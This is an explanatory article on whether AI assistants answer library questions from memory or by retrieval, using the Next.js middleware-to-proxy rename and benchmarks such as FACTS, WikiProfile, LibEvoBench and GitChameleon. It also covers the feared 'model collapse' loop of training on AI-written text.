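# Looking Up Versus Remembering: How AI Assistants Answer Technical Questions, and Whether Training on AI-Written Answers Degrades Them

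## How an assistant answers a technical question, and the feared loop

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. The assistant can answer a technical question using only the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. This is called parametric recall. It can also search for a document and place it in the model's input before the model writes, which is called retrieval-augmented answering. The choice hardly matters for a question like how to sort a list, but it matters a good deal for questions about software libraries, whose makers rename features, remove them and change defaults several times a year.

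The choice also bears on a longer-term worry. Models learned to answer technical questions largely from answers people posted on public websites. Models now write many of the answers on these sites, and later models may learn from those pages or look them up. The fear that this loop will ruin the models is nicknamed "ouroboros", after the snake that eats its own tail.

### One request, two file names

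A developer might type "Log every request to the console" to a coding agent (an assistant that can edit files and run commands) in a project that uses Next.js, a website framework that Vercel maintains. Vercel's engineers used this wording in a test, which they described in January 2026 in a note on a Next.js code change, *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval*. They chose it because it does not name the feature it requires.

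That feature is a file whose code runs before the site answers a visitor. Up to version 15 the file was middleware.ts. With version 16, released on October 21, 2025, Next.js (2025) renamed it proxy.ts and told developers to rename the function inside it as well. A minimal current answer looks like this:

```ts
// proxy.ts
import type { NextRequest } from 'next/server'

export function proxy(request: NextRequest) {
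  console.log(request.method, request.nextUrl.pathname)
}
```

The older answer is the same code with "middleware" in both places. Agents that relied on their training wrote it, and the section on software makers' tests covers how often they did so.

The older answer does little harm for now. Version 16 still accepts middleware.ts for code that runs on the Edge runtime, a slimmed-down server environment, but Vercel has deprecated the file and plans to remove it. So the log lines probably appear today, and the project breaks at some later upgrade. A model that always gave the newest answer would be wrong in a version 15 project, because that version does not use a file called proxy.ts. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* mentions this reverse case. The right answer depends on the version installed in the project.

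### What training stores

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of real text. The training program then slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces $-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$, summed over trillions of tokens. The process does not store facts as separate entries with dates.

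For a given context, the probabilities that make this sum smallest are the shares found in the training text. As an invented example, suppose a thousand pages explain how to log requests in Next.js, 950 with middleware.ts and 50 with proxy.ts. A model that fits those pages perfectly gives middleware.ts a probability of 95%, and if it always writes the most likely continuation, it writes middleware.ts every time. If the input specified version 16, the relevant shares would be those among pages about that version. The request contains no version number, so the agent has to open the project's list of packages to find one.

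The real counts are unknown, but they surely lean the same way. Next.js introduced middleware in version 12, according to the version history on its current reference page, *proxy.js*, so there are four major versions' worth of tutorials, forum threads and public code.

Frequency matters only for things that are in the training data. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which that data holds little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two months before Next.js 16 came out. Without looking it up, neither model could give the new file name except by a lucky guess, however the question is worded.

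A model reaches users well after its training data ends. Mark McDonald of Google DeepMind, in his June 2026 talk *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, put the usual gap at six to twelve months. Before release, the lab has to collect and clean the data, pre-train the model, post-train it (the phase that shapes its skills and manner) and evaluate it. Labs also often reuse a dataset for the next generation of models, which lengthens the gap. McDonald gave an example from Google, which had replaced the library that programmers use to call its Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept writing code for the old library, and that code called Gemini 1.0, which Google had already shut down, so a newcomer's first program failed.

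The gap between training cutoff and release has since narrowed at some labs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists training data up to January 2026 and a release on June 9, a little over four months after the end of January. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a June cutoff and a September 1 release for the next version, a gap of about two months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and the model launched on Amazon's cloud on September 8, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. All of these cutoffs fall after the release of Next.js 16, so these models have very likely seen proxy.ts. Only a test can show whether a few months of new pages outweigh the old pages from four versions.

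A lab can also teach the new answer directly during post-training instead of waiting. Google has begun doing this with examples of its own library, though McDonald conceded that it does little for everyone else's libraries.

### Why question-and-answer sites mattered

Stack Overflow, the best-known question-and-answer site for programmers, is very well suited to next-token prediction. A page opens with a problem in a programmer's own words, followed by an answer, usually with code, that other programmers have voted on and corrected in the comments. People describe problems to an assistant in much the same way. Contributors also published under a Creative Commons licence that allowed reuse.

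Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the site, does not mind that assistants now intercept the common questions. In a July 2026 talk, Coding Horror's *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love*, he argued that the point was always to spare programmers the need to ask. He added that models had solved a problem he had thought nearly impossible, matching a question in new wording to an existing answer. But he worries about where the next training data will come from once everyone is "privately whispering to LLMs".

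The file rename shows why he has a point. Without AI assistants, someone who upgraded to version 16 and saw an unfamiliar deprecation notice would ask about it in public. A stranger would answer, and a later model could train on the resulting page. If the same person asks an assistant privately, no such page appears. Stack Overflow's decline (measured in a later section) therefore creates a shortage of new training material even if nobody posts a wrong answer. People often confuse this shortage with contamination, which is a separate problem.

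### Looking it up, step by step

Whether an assistant can search depends first on the product and its settings. OpenAI offers developers web search as a separate tool. With Anthropic's Claude models, an organisation's administrator can switch web search off, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. When search is available, the logging request passes through six steps, and the answer can go wrong at any of them.

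The model begins by producing either a call to the search tool or an answer. A task like "Log every request to the console" looks neither new nor difficult, and the familiar solution has a high probability. This may be the most awkward step to get wrong, because a stale answer doesn't look stale and the later steps can't help if the model doesn't search. Vercel's engineers concluded that it was better to take the decision away from the agent by always keeping an index of the documentation in its input. Recent releases of Next.js include the full documentation in the package, and Next.js now adds to each project a notice for coding agents that begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know".

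If the model does search, it writes the query with the vocabulary it has. A model trained before October 2025 will search for something like "Next.js middleware log requests", which puts the old answer into the query. A query that just described the task and gave the version number would do better.

A search engine then ranks pages, roughly by how well they match the query and how much other signals favour them. Many pages are relevant to the middleware query. The Next.js version 15 reference page is still online. CodeSignal's *Logging API Requests*, a programming lesson, covers the same task in src/middleware.ts, and a Vercel lesson does it the current way, in proxy.ts. All of these pages are competent, and the outdated ones match an outdated query very well. Pages written by models also enter the answer at this stage if they rank well enough.

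Next the assistant copies passages from the top pages into the model's input. A passage can easily lose the line that dates it. For instance, the rules for restricting the feature to certain addresses are almost word for word the same on the version 15 middleware page and the current proxy page, so a fragment of either gives little hint of its age. Too much text is also a problem. When McDonald's team pointed agents to two full technical specifications of more than 80,000 tokens each, some of the older models did worse.

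Looking up a passage does not change the model's weights, so when it writes its answer they still favour middleware.ts, while the passage may use proxy.ts. This clash between supplied text and training is called a context-memory conflict. The answer may follow the passage, the training or a mix of the two. Following the passage helps only when the passage is right. If a recent model retrieves the CodeSignal lesson for a version 16 project, the lookup can turn a good answer into an outdated one.

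Assistants add citations last, and a link need not support the sentence next to it. Pedro Dias, a search consultant, complains in Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* about correct answers whose cited sources do not back them up. The logging request could produce something worse if the model writes middleware.ts from its weights and links to the current reference page. Anyone who clicks will spot the mismatch, but most readers will probably take the link as reassurance.

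Unlike an assistant answering a history question, a coding agent can also run the project. Next.js has a notice for projects that still contain the old middleware file, and its page *Renaming Middleware to Proxy* explains the notice. Running the project is an external check, a test of the output that does not depend on the model that wrote it. Its value depends on what the agent tests for. The old file would probably pass a test that only looked for a line in the console.

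### Copied answers and generated answers

Recycled text on the web is either copied human text or text that a model composed. Discussions of training AI on AI-written text tend to lump the two together, though the distinction is useful.

If scraper sites republish each of the 950 middleware pages once, the web will hold 1,900 of them and 50 proxy pages, and the new answer's share will fall from 5% to about 2.6%. The copies add no new mistakes. They only change the weight of what people had already written, in this case towards an answer that is going out of date. Labs commonly remove near-identical passages from their training data, which undoes much of the effect.

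A model that composes an answer can produce something nobody has written. The obvious example here would be a file with the new name, proxy.ts, that exports a function with the old name, middleware. Version 16 requires either a default export or a function named proxy, so this hybrid breaks a rule that both the old and new recipes follow. Duplicate filters will not catch it, because each model-written page is worded a little differently. Once it is online, people can copy it.

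A model can write a correct explanation of proxy.ts if the current reference page is in its input, and that explanation then adds to the 50. People also make hybrid errors. The distinction helps identify where new errors can come from, but not how many there will be.

### Two loops and one snake

Model-written pages can reach later answers by two routes, which work at very different speeds.

In the training loop, people publish or store model output and a lab then trains a later model on it. Communications of the ACM describes the ordinary course of events: people use ChatGPT to write things, post them online, and the companies scrape the web for the next model. Researchers study a purified form. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) the loop starts from a model $p_0$ trained on real text. At generation $t$ the previous model writes a set of texts $D_t$, and the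 same training procedure $A$ continues on those texts:

$$p_t = A(p_{t-1};\, D_t)$$

The paper compares this with a control, a copy of $p_0$ that gets the same amount of further training on fresh real text each time. The control separates the effect of machine-written text from the effect of extra training. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) studies a variant in which each generation is a new model trained from scratch, which is closer to how companies build their major models. The laboratory versions differ from the web in how much human text remains in the training data, and much of the later disagreement comes from this difference.

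The retrieval loop can spread a mistake without any retraining. Suppose a model writes a post on logging in Next.js 16 that gives the wrong file name, and someone publishes it. Once a search engine has indexed the post, another assistant can retrieve it, repeat the mistake and cite the post. This can all happen within a day. The mistake is also easier to undo than one in a model's weights, because deleting or demoting the page stops the spread, while a mistake in the weights stays until the lab trains again.

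People first used the ouroboros, a snake eating its own tail, to describe the training loop, before ChatGPT existed. On July 27, 2022, the writer Venkatesh Rao credited "the ouroboros problem" of models trained on model output to the theorist Benjamin Bratton and colleagues, in a post preserved by the blog New Savanna (2022). Rao linked to an essay that Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas had published that month in the magazine *Noema*. A year later, Bresge (2023) brought the phrase "AI ouroboros" to general readers, also to describe training, in *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to 'model collapse,' researchers warn*. Dias had used "digital ouroboros" in the same sense but has since changed his mind about when the loop occurs. His 2026 article places it in search, each time somebody asks a question.

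The training loop has other names. Making Science Public's *From contamination to collapse* (2024), a history of these metaphors, traces them from pollution to mad cow disease, which spread among cattle fed the remains of other cattle. The disease inspired the name "Model Autophagy Disorder", or MAD. The sociologist Jathan Sadowski's term "Habsburg AI", which University of Technology Sydney (2026) also lists, compares the loop to royal inbreeding. The name that stuck is "model collapse", which some writers use to mean a loss of accuracy, some a loss of variety, and some both.

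### The claims to test

The pessimistic claim is that models trained on their own answers must degrade. Scientific American reported that even small amounts of machine-written text eventually poison the model that trains on them, that errors build up with each generation, and that there are few obvious remedies. Nicolas Papernot, who co-authored the paper behind Bresge's article, compared the process for the University of Toronto to photocopying a photocopy. A model's output contains too much of what is common and too little of what is rare. The next model trains on that output as if it represented the world accurately, so its own output is skewed a little further, and its mistakes become training data in turn. In the logging example, the rare item is proxy.ts in its first year, which is the knowledge one would least like to lose.

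Because this claim includes the word "must", one realistic training method that stops the decline would refute it, but not the milder claim that careless training on model output does harm.

The optimistic claim is that looking things up, keeping human data and checking output prevent the damage. Looking things up bypasses the weights, but it depends on pages written by people who know the software, and the retrieval loop threatens that supply. Labs can also keep training on old human text, which should guard against forgetting but can't supply anything new. An archive that closed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost entirely human-written, but it contains nothing about proxy.ts. Adding clean human text later is also difficult. Papernot expected that telling it apart from machine text would get harder as models improved, and doubted that rival companies would readily cooperate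 on collecting it.

Checking may be the strongest of these safeguards for code. In the same 2022 post, Rao wrote that learning from one's own output is fine in a closed world like chess or Go, but degenerates into an echo chamber in an open one. The rules of chess determine who won, whoever proposed the moves. Programming is closer to chess than most subjects are, since running the project exposes the hybrid file and flags the deprecated one. But running the code can't settle some of the questions programmers ask. For example, the Next.js reference page recommends the proxy feature only as a last resort, and a compiler can't determine whether logging every request is a good enough reason to use it.

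## Closed-book tests: what models recall without looking anything up

A closed-book test asks a model questions without giving it a search tool or documents, so the score measures what the model remembers from training. Most of these tests use trivia questions whose answers don't change, and a few ask about software.

### Closed-book scores and search scores

The obvious way to measure what searching adds is to compare a model's closed-book score with its score when it can search. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, launched in December 2025 with the data-science platform Kaggle, appears to provide both scores. Its closed-book part has 2,104 trivia questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Its search part has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same search engine.

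*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives results for 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on the closed-book part and 73.2% on the search part, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% and 63.9%. Searching appears to have added 43 points for Claude and almost nothing for Gemini. The full headline of Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* ends with "and Shows Search Tools Help".

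These two scores can't show that, because the two parts use different questions. For the closed-book part, the team started with commonly asked questions and kept only those that none of five open-weight models could answer from memory. For the search part, it removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching, and most of the remaining questions take several steps. One requires adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers, which a model can get wrong even after finding every page it needs. Cheng and colleagues do not report how Claude Opus 4.5 did on the boxer question without search or on the harmonica player question with search.

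They do report one like-for-like comparison. On two-step questions, which asked, for example, for the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse instead of John Lennon's, the Gemini models of the time got 30% right with search off and 38% with it on. Those models are old and the questions were deliberately indirect, so the result is a poor guide to how much search helps a current assistant answer a direct question.

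Scores on both parts have risen since. On March 25, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both leaderboards, with 78.9% closed-book and 85.6% with search, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8% at launch.

Closed-book scores also mix memory with willingness to guess. GPT-5 mini got only 16% of the FACTS closed-book questions right, but it declined to answer two thirds of them and was right on about half of those it tried. In Epoch AI's run of the 1,000 factual questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to guess, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. This is a sensible fix for trivia rankings, but an assistant that can search should look something up when it doesn't know the answer. A model that guesses confidently may therefore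 serve its users worse even if it scores better on these tests.

To deal with guessing, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* instead subtracts points for wrong answers, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Claude Opus 4.1 led an early round of this test with 4.8 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, and by late October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Models have become better at recalling facts, or at declining to answer when they can't.

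### Stored facts and recalled facts

A wrong closed-book answer can mean that the model never stored the fact during training, or that it stored the fact but failed to produce it. This difference affects when an assistant should search, because the model might recall a stored fact with more effort but needs an outside source for a missing one.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to tell these cases apart. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which labs very likely include in their training data, and had a model write ten questions about each. One fact is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

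The ten questions measure encoding, recall and recognition, which Calderon and Yona (2026) define in Google Research's August summary of the work, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* Encoding means that the model's weights hold the fact. Two questions test it by giving the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. One has the model continue the text, and the other adds a question after it. Recall means producing the fact without that opening. Four questions test it by asking for the bassist and for the band, each in a formal and a chatty wording. Recognition means picking the right answer from four options. The last four questions test it with multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

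Each model answered each question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ were correct and $i_q$ incorrect, the grade is $g(q) = c_q/(c_q+i_q)$. For a fact $f$ with encoding questions $E_f$ and recall questions $Q_f$, the definitions are:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

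One success out of two is enough for a fact to count as stored, but the model has to pass all four recall questions to count as knowing it.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% directly. They still missed 11–12% when they could think (write out intermediate text before answering). Some of the direct recall failures come from the strict definition of recall, which requires passing all four questions. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent questions would pass all four only 66% of the time. The real questions are far from independent, so the effect is smaller. The same definition applies when thinking is on, so it can't explain the improvement.

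The results are quite different for smaller models. In Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (another word for weights), the share of facts the models had failed to store fell from 85% to 23% as size increased. Failures to recall stored facts then made up a growing share of the errors. Older work on smaller models attributed their trouble with obscure facts to limited capacity, which was probably right for those models.

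For the largest models, a fact's rarity affects recall more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 correctly answered questions about 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when the order was reversed. In multiple choice this gap disappeared for most models, so they could recognise answers they couldn't produce. This may affect technical questions, because a reference page usually names a feature and then describes it, while a developer who types "Log every request to the console" has the description and needs the name.

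Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts it had not stored, the figure was 5–20%. When asked where the band Oasis played its first show, a model that thinks can first write down what it associates with the band's early days in Manchester. This makes its input more like the kind of training text that contained the answer, the Boardwalk club, so the model is more likely to produce that name. If the model never stored the name during training, the added context can't help it recall the name, and it can only make an educated guess.

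Calderon and colleagues also considered more mundane explanations for the benefit of thinking. Thinking might only make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by chance. Answers should then become less consistent, but in models trained to think they became more consistent. Consistency did fall in Gemma 3, which was only prompted to reason step by step, so the benefit may depend on training. The model might also be deducing the answer from other facts. The data do not rule this out, though it seems unlikely for facts that take only one step.

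These results don't carry over directly to software. WikiProfile deliberately uses facts that do not change and have a single right answer, and it cautions that its findings may not hold outside Wikipedia. There aren't thousands of pages naming a different bassist, but many pages use the older name for proxy.ts, which was correct when they were written. Thinking harder might bring up either name.

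### Functions that change between versions

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML from Delft University of Technology and the software company JetBrains, comes closer to the problem. It tested what models remember about PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for scientific computing. The test covered ten versions each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy, chosen by counting which versions public GitHub projects use. Many projects stay on versions several years old.

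For every version, the team recorded which functions exist and their signatures, meaning the parameters that each function accepts. A function is "stable" if it has the same signature in every version covered, and "evolving" if some version added it, removed it or changed its parameters. Depending on the library, 33–71% of functions are evolving. There are three tasks:

- API Calling: fill in a missing function call in real code from a project that uses a known version.
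- API Identification: name a function from a description of what it does.
- Signature Recall: write out a function's full signature, given its name and the version.

Cipollone and colleagues report over 125,000 test items and more than 16,000 functions, but the items in their table add up to 124,426. They reached the 16,000 figure by counting a function once for each task in which it appears, and they tracked 11,386 distinct functions.

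The 13 models were five from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5), three of Google's Gemini Flash models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They answered without tools and, in the main runs, without thinking. To rank them, the team devised the Software Evolution Understanding Score, or SEUS. For a given library $\ell$ and task $t$, let $S_v$ be a model's score on stable functions at version $v$, and $E_v$ its score on evolving ones. The two are combined in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low:

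$$B_v = \frac{2 S_v E_v}{S_v + E_v}$$

$$\text{SEUS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(\ell,t)} \Big( \operatorname{mean}_v(B_v) - 0.5\,\operatorname{sd}_v(E_v) - 0.5\,A_{\ell,t} \Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of library–task pairs. The standard deviation $\operatorname{sd}_v(E_v)$ penalises a model that does well on some versions and badly on others. $A_{\ell,t}$ is the share of answers on evolving functions that would have been right for another version, so it penalises mixing up versions. For GPT-5.4, scores of 92.0 and 86.4 have a harmonic mean of about 89, and the penalties subtract 2.0 and 1.0 points, leaving 86. The 0.5 weights are arbitrary, but the ranking barely changed when the team varied them between 0 and 1.

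| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | SEUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 52.6 |

Overall, every model did worse on evolving functions than on stable ones. The gap was small for the oldest versions and widened towards the newest, while scores on stable functions stayed flat. The gap also appeared when the team repeated two of the tasks on three other libraries, including the web framework Django. The exceptions were in filling in NumPy calls, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on evolving functions (72.3%) than on stable ones (65.9%), and a few other models showed no gap or a reversed one.

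Cipollone and colleagues call the decline a structural result of how labs train models. The three Qwen sizes partly support this, since the bigger models scored higher but declined at almost the same rate. I would be more cautious about models from different generations. The gap was 12.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 5.6 for GPT-5.4, so something in OpenAI's training more than halved it. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra came out too late for the test.

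### Why mixed versions produce wrong answers

A model's training data contains code from many versions at once, mostly without labels. Write $x$ for the code so far, $a$ for a possible next call and $v$ for a version. A model that fits its data well gives $a$ roughly this probability:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, v)$$

This is an average over versions, weighted by how likely each version is given the code. When the code gives no clue to the version, the average equals the shares in the training text, as in the made-up example of 950 middleware.ts pages and 50 proxy.ts pages.

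Naming the version should fix this by putting all the weight on a single $v$, but most models gained almost nothing when Cipollone and colleagues added a line with the library and its version number to the code. This is likely because a model can only use the version number if it has learned $p(a \mid x, v)$ separately for each version. That requires training text in which the version number and the code appear together, and in the projects that the team collected, the number sits in a separate file. With thinking, the gain on evolving PyTorch functions was between 1.7 and 2.8 points for the three models tested this way, compared with between −0.1 and 1.6 without it. The gap still widened with thinking, from 4.7 points at the oldest PyTorch version to 10.9 at the newest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 5.6 to 11.5 without it.

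Knowledge cutoffs explain only part of the widening gap. Among models with a cutoff inside the range of versions, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. But the gap also widens for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are later than every version in the benchmark. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that scores depend on how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training.

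Rarity in the training data could produce much the same pattern without any confusion between versions. Stable functions have existed throughout the period, so plenty of code uses them. The evolving group includes functions added in recent versions, which few people have written about yet. The benchmark does not separate these two explanations, and the team did not have the training data to check.

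The errors suggest that models get function names wrong because the functions are rare, and parameters wrong because they mix up versions. When models had to choose a function, they almost never picked one from the wrong version (around 1% of answers or less for nearly every model). In Signature Recall, parameters from another version typically made up 6–14% of the parameters a model listed. When models chose the wrong function, they mostly picked another real one or made up a name. Cipollone and colleagues describe the errors as mainly confusion rather than fabrication, but this depends on the model and the task. When identifying PyTorch functions, GPT-5.1 gave a name that never existed 34% of the time and a real but wrong one 10% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the figures were about 7% and 8%.

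Like the old middleware file, a familiar old function that still works produces no error, whereas an invented name at least fails when someone runs the code.

### What the documentation and search results mean

In *LibEvoBench*, models typically scored 10 to 20 points higher at filling in calls when the prompt included documentation. This documentation was a description of the missing function, at most 600 characters long, with the function's name and any mention of versions removed, rather than a current reference page. Without it, a model has to guess from the surrounding code what the developer wanted to do next, so much of the gain probably comes from a clearer question. Such a description can't tell a model that a parameter has changed, so testing whether models follow documentation that contradicts their training needs a different experiment.

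The team also ran one test in which the model could look things up. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and asked it to fill in 16,444 PyTorch calls, each with the version stated. The model could think before answering, so it had a chance to consider whether its memory of that version was reliable, but it never searched. The system prompt may be partly responsible, because it described the model as a code completion assistant and told it to output only the replacement text.

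## Experiments that put current documentation in front of the model

Several research groups have put current documentation directly into a model's input and tested the code it writes, so the results don't depend on whether the model chooses to search. If the documentation contradicts what the model learned in training, the code shows whether the model followed the documentation or its training.

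### 270 changes the models had never seen

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct of these tests. It uses 270 changes from the release notes of eight Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and pandas. All the changes were released after December 2023, and the team chose models whose training data ended earlier. In 45 cases the library had deprecated or removed a function and recommended another. In 128 it had changed a function's name, parameters or return type. The remaining 97 changes were new functions.

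The eleven models were three sizes each of DeepSeek-Coder and Meta's Code Llama, four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on output from its reasoning model R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each had to write a short program demonstrating the changed function. In one condition, the prompt contained only a one- or two-sentence notice about the change. In the other, it also contained the function's official documentation, including its signature, parameter descriptions and usage examples.

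The team scored the programs in two stages:

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{programs that use the change at least partly}}{\text{all programs}}$$

$$\text{executable rate} = \frac{\text{programs that use the change and run}}{\text{programs that use the change at least partly}}$$

GPT-5 mini judged whether each program adopted the change, and agreed with human reviewers on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs. The team then ran every adopting program with the library version that introduced the change. The executable rate leaves out programs that ignored the change, because these can run without using the function in question. It therefore overstates how often a developer would have got what they asked for. The last column of the table gives that frequency, calculated from the study's counts.

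| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Adopted and ran, out of 2,970 programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice only | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Notice and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, plus instructions to reason and check | 95% | 73.9% | 67% |

The two rates are averages that give the three kinds of change equal weight, while the last column counts programs.

The third row adds two instructions. The first, a chain-of-thought prompt, is to analyse the notice and the documentation before writing code. The second, a self-reflection prompt, is to check the draft for the old function, missing parameters and invented ones, and to start again if the model finds any. Ashik and colleagues report a combined relative gain of 11.33% in the executable rate. The absolute rise is about 7.5 percentage points, most of it from self-reflection.

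The study has no closed-book condition, with neither the notice nor the documentation, so it can't show how much the notice helped or whether a particular model had learned the old function. The models are also weak by current standards. With documentation, GPT-4o mini had the highest executable rate, 76.63%, and the smallest Qwen model reached about 50%.

### How an old name gets into a new program

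One of the 270 changes shows how a context-memory conflict can produce broken code. NumPy's histogram function, which counts how many values fall into each of a series of ranges, used to be available through SciPy as well, but SciPy has since removed the duplicate. The notice lists the old name as removed and ends with "Use numpy.histogram directly."

```python
# Fails once SciPy has removed the duplicate
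import scipy
counts, edges = scipy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3], bins=3)

# Works
import numpy
counts, edges = numpy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3], bins=3)
```

A model can write the old scipy.histogram call even with the notice in front of it, because the notice and the training data both feed into a single prediction. The notice raises the probability of "numpy", old code in the training data raises the probability of "scipy", and no separate step decides which source to trust. The notice also contains the old name, which may make the model more likely to repeat it. If the program opens with "import scipy", a natural start in reply to a message about SciPy, then scipy.histogram becomes a likely continuation.

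Models varied widely in how often they used the recommended replacement instead of the old function. With only the notice, Code Llama 13B used the replacement in 7 of the 45 cases of deprecation or removal, while Code Llama 34B used it in 40. Adding the documentation raised the smaller model's count to 40 as well. The notice already named the replacement, so the documentation gave no new instruction about which function to use, only more text about the right one.

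Of the 2,970 programs written with the documentation and both extra instructions, 195 still did not adopt the change. GPT-5 mini sorted these failures: 42.1% left the change out, 16.4% used only the old function, and 12.3% mixed old and new. So under the best conditions, only about 56 programs, or 2% of the total, visibly used the old function. When the function was new, the usual failure was to invent one that doesn't exist.

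Some of these failures would not bother a developer. NumPy 2.0 added the function unique_values, but GPT-4o mini called the older numpy.unique and stored the result in a variable named "unique_values". The study counts this as an omission, but numpy.unique still exists and the program prints the right values.

Another 781 programs adopted the change and then crashed. About half of these crashes (52.1%) came from misusing the function, mostly by passing wrong parameters or misunderstanding its behavior. The rest were unrelated to the change, and many were syntax errors. So a good part of the remaining failure rate reflects the poor programming of small models and is weak evidence of conflicts with memory.

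The conflict is probably strongest when a library changes a parameter of an existing function, because the old call still looks right. Modified functions had the lowest executable rate with documentation, 58.19%. For two models, adding the documentation reduced the number of working programs among these 128 changes, from 94 to 87 for GPT-4o mini and from 44 to 17 for Code Llama 13B. Ashik and colleagues don't explain Code Llama's drop, but the model can't simply be unable to use the documentation, since the reasoning and self-reflection prompts raised it to 77.

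### What documentation adds to memory

GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark of 328 Python problems from 26 libraries, allows the like-for-like comparison that the two FACTS leaderboards don't. Each problem specifies a library version, and a solution has to pass hidden tests that run with that version. The problems in *GitChameleon* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) come from versions released between 2014 and 2023, which most of the models had seen in training. As in *LibEvoBench*, the model has to pick the right version's code from several it has learned.

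The newest answer is often wrong here. The project page, *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026), describes a task fixed at PyTorch 1.9 that needs the logarithm of a probability from the normal distribution. PyTorch added a function for this in version 1.11, so the correct solution has to call SciPy. A model that uses the PyTorch function fails because version 1.9 doesn't have it, just as proxy.ts fails in a Next.js 15 project.

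The best single-pass score was 51.2%, from OpenAI's o1, and the best score with documentation was 59.4%, from Claude 4 Sonnet. The effect of documentation is clearer within the same model. With it, GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 48.8% to 56.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.0% to 56.7%. The search picked three documents from a collection of 536 and found only about half of the ones each problem needed, so a better search might have raised scores further.

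The gains are much larger for less common libraries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, picked four Python libraries that fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub import: Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. They removed one function call from a working piece of code, showed the model the expected output, and asked it to fill the gap. Without documentation, the four models averaged between 18% and 41%, depending on the library. Adding the top five documentation pages from a keyword search raised these averages by 83% to 220% in relative terms. The average for Ibis rose from 19% to 57%. For pandas, which millions of files import, it rose from 56% to 80%.

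These percentages are close to an upper limit because each documentation page contained the example the team had used to build the task. In a separate test on 133 Ivy functions, the team used pages that showed a different example. GPT-4o mini's score still rose from 44% to 79% when it received the right page, so copying the answer can't explain the whole gain.

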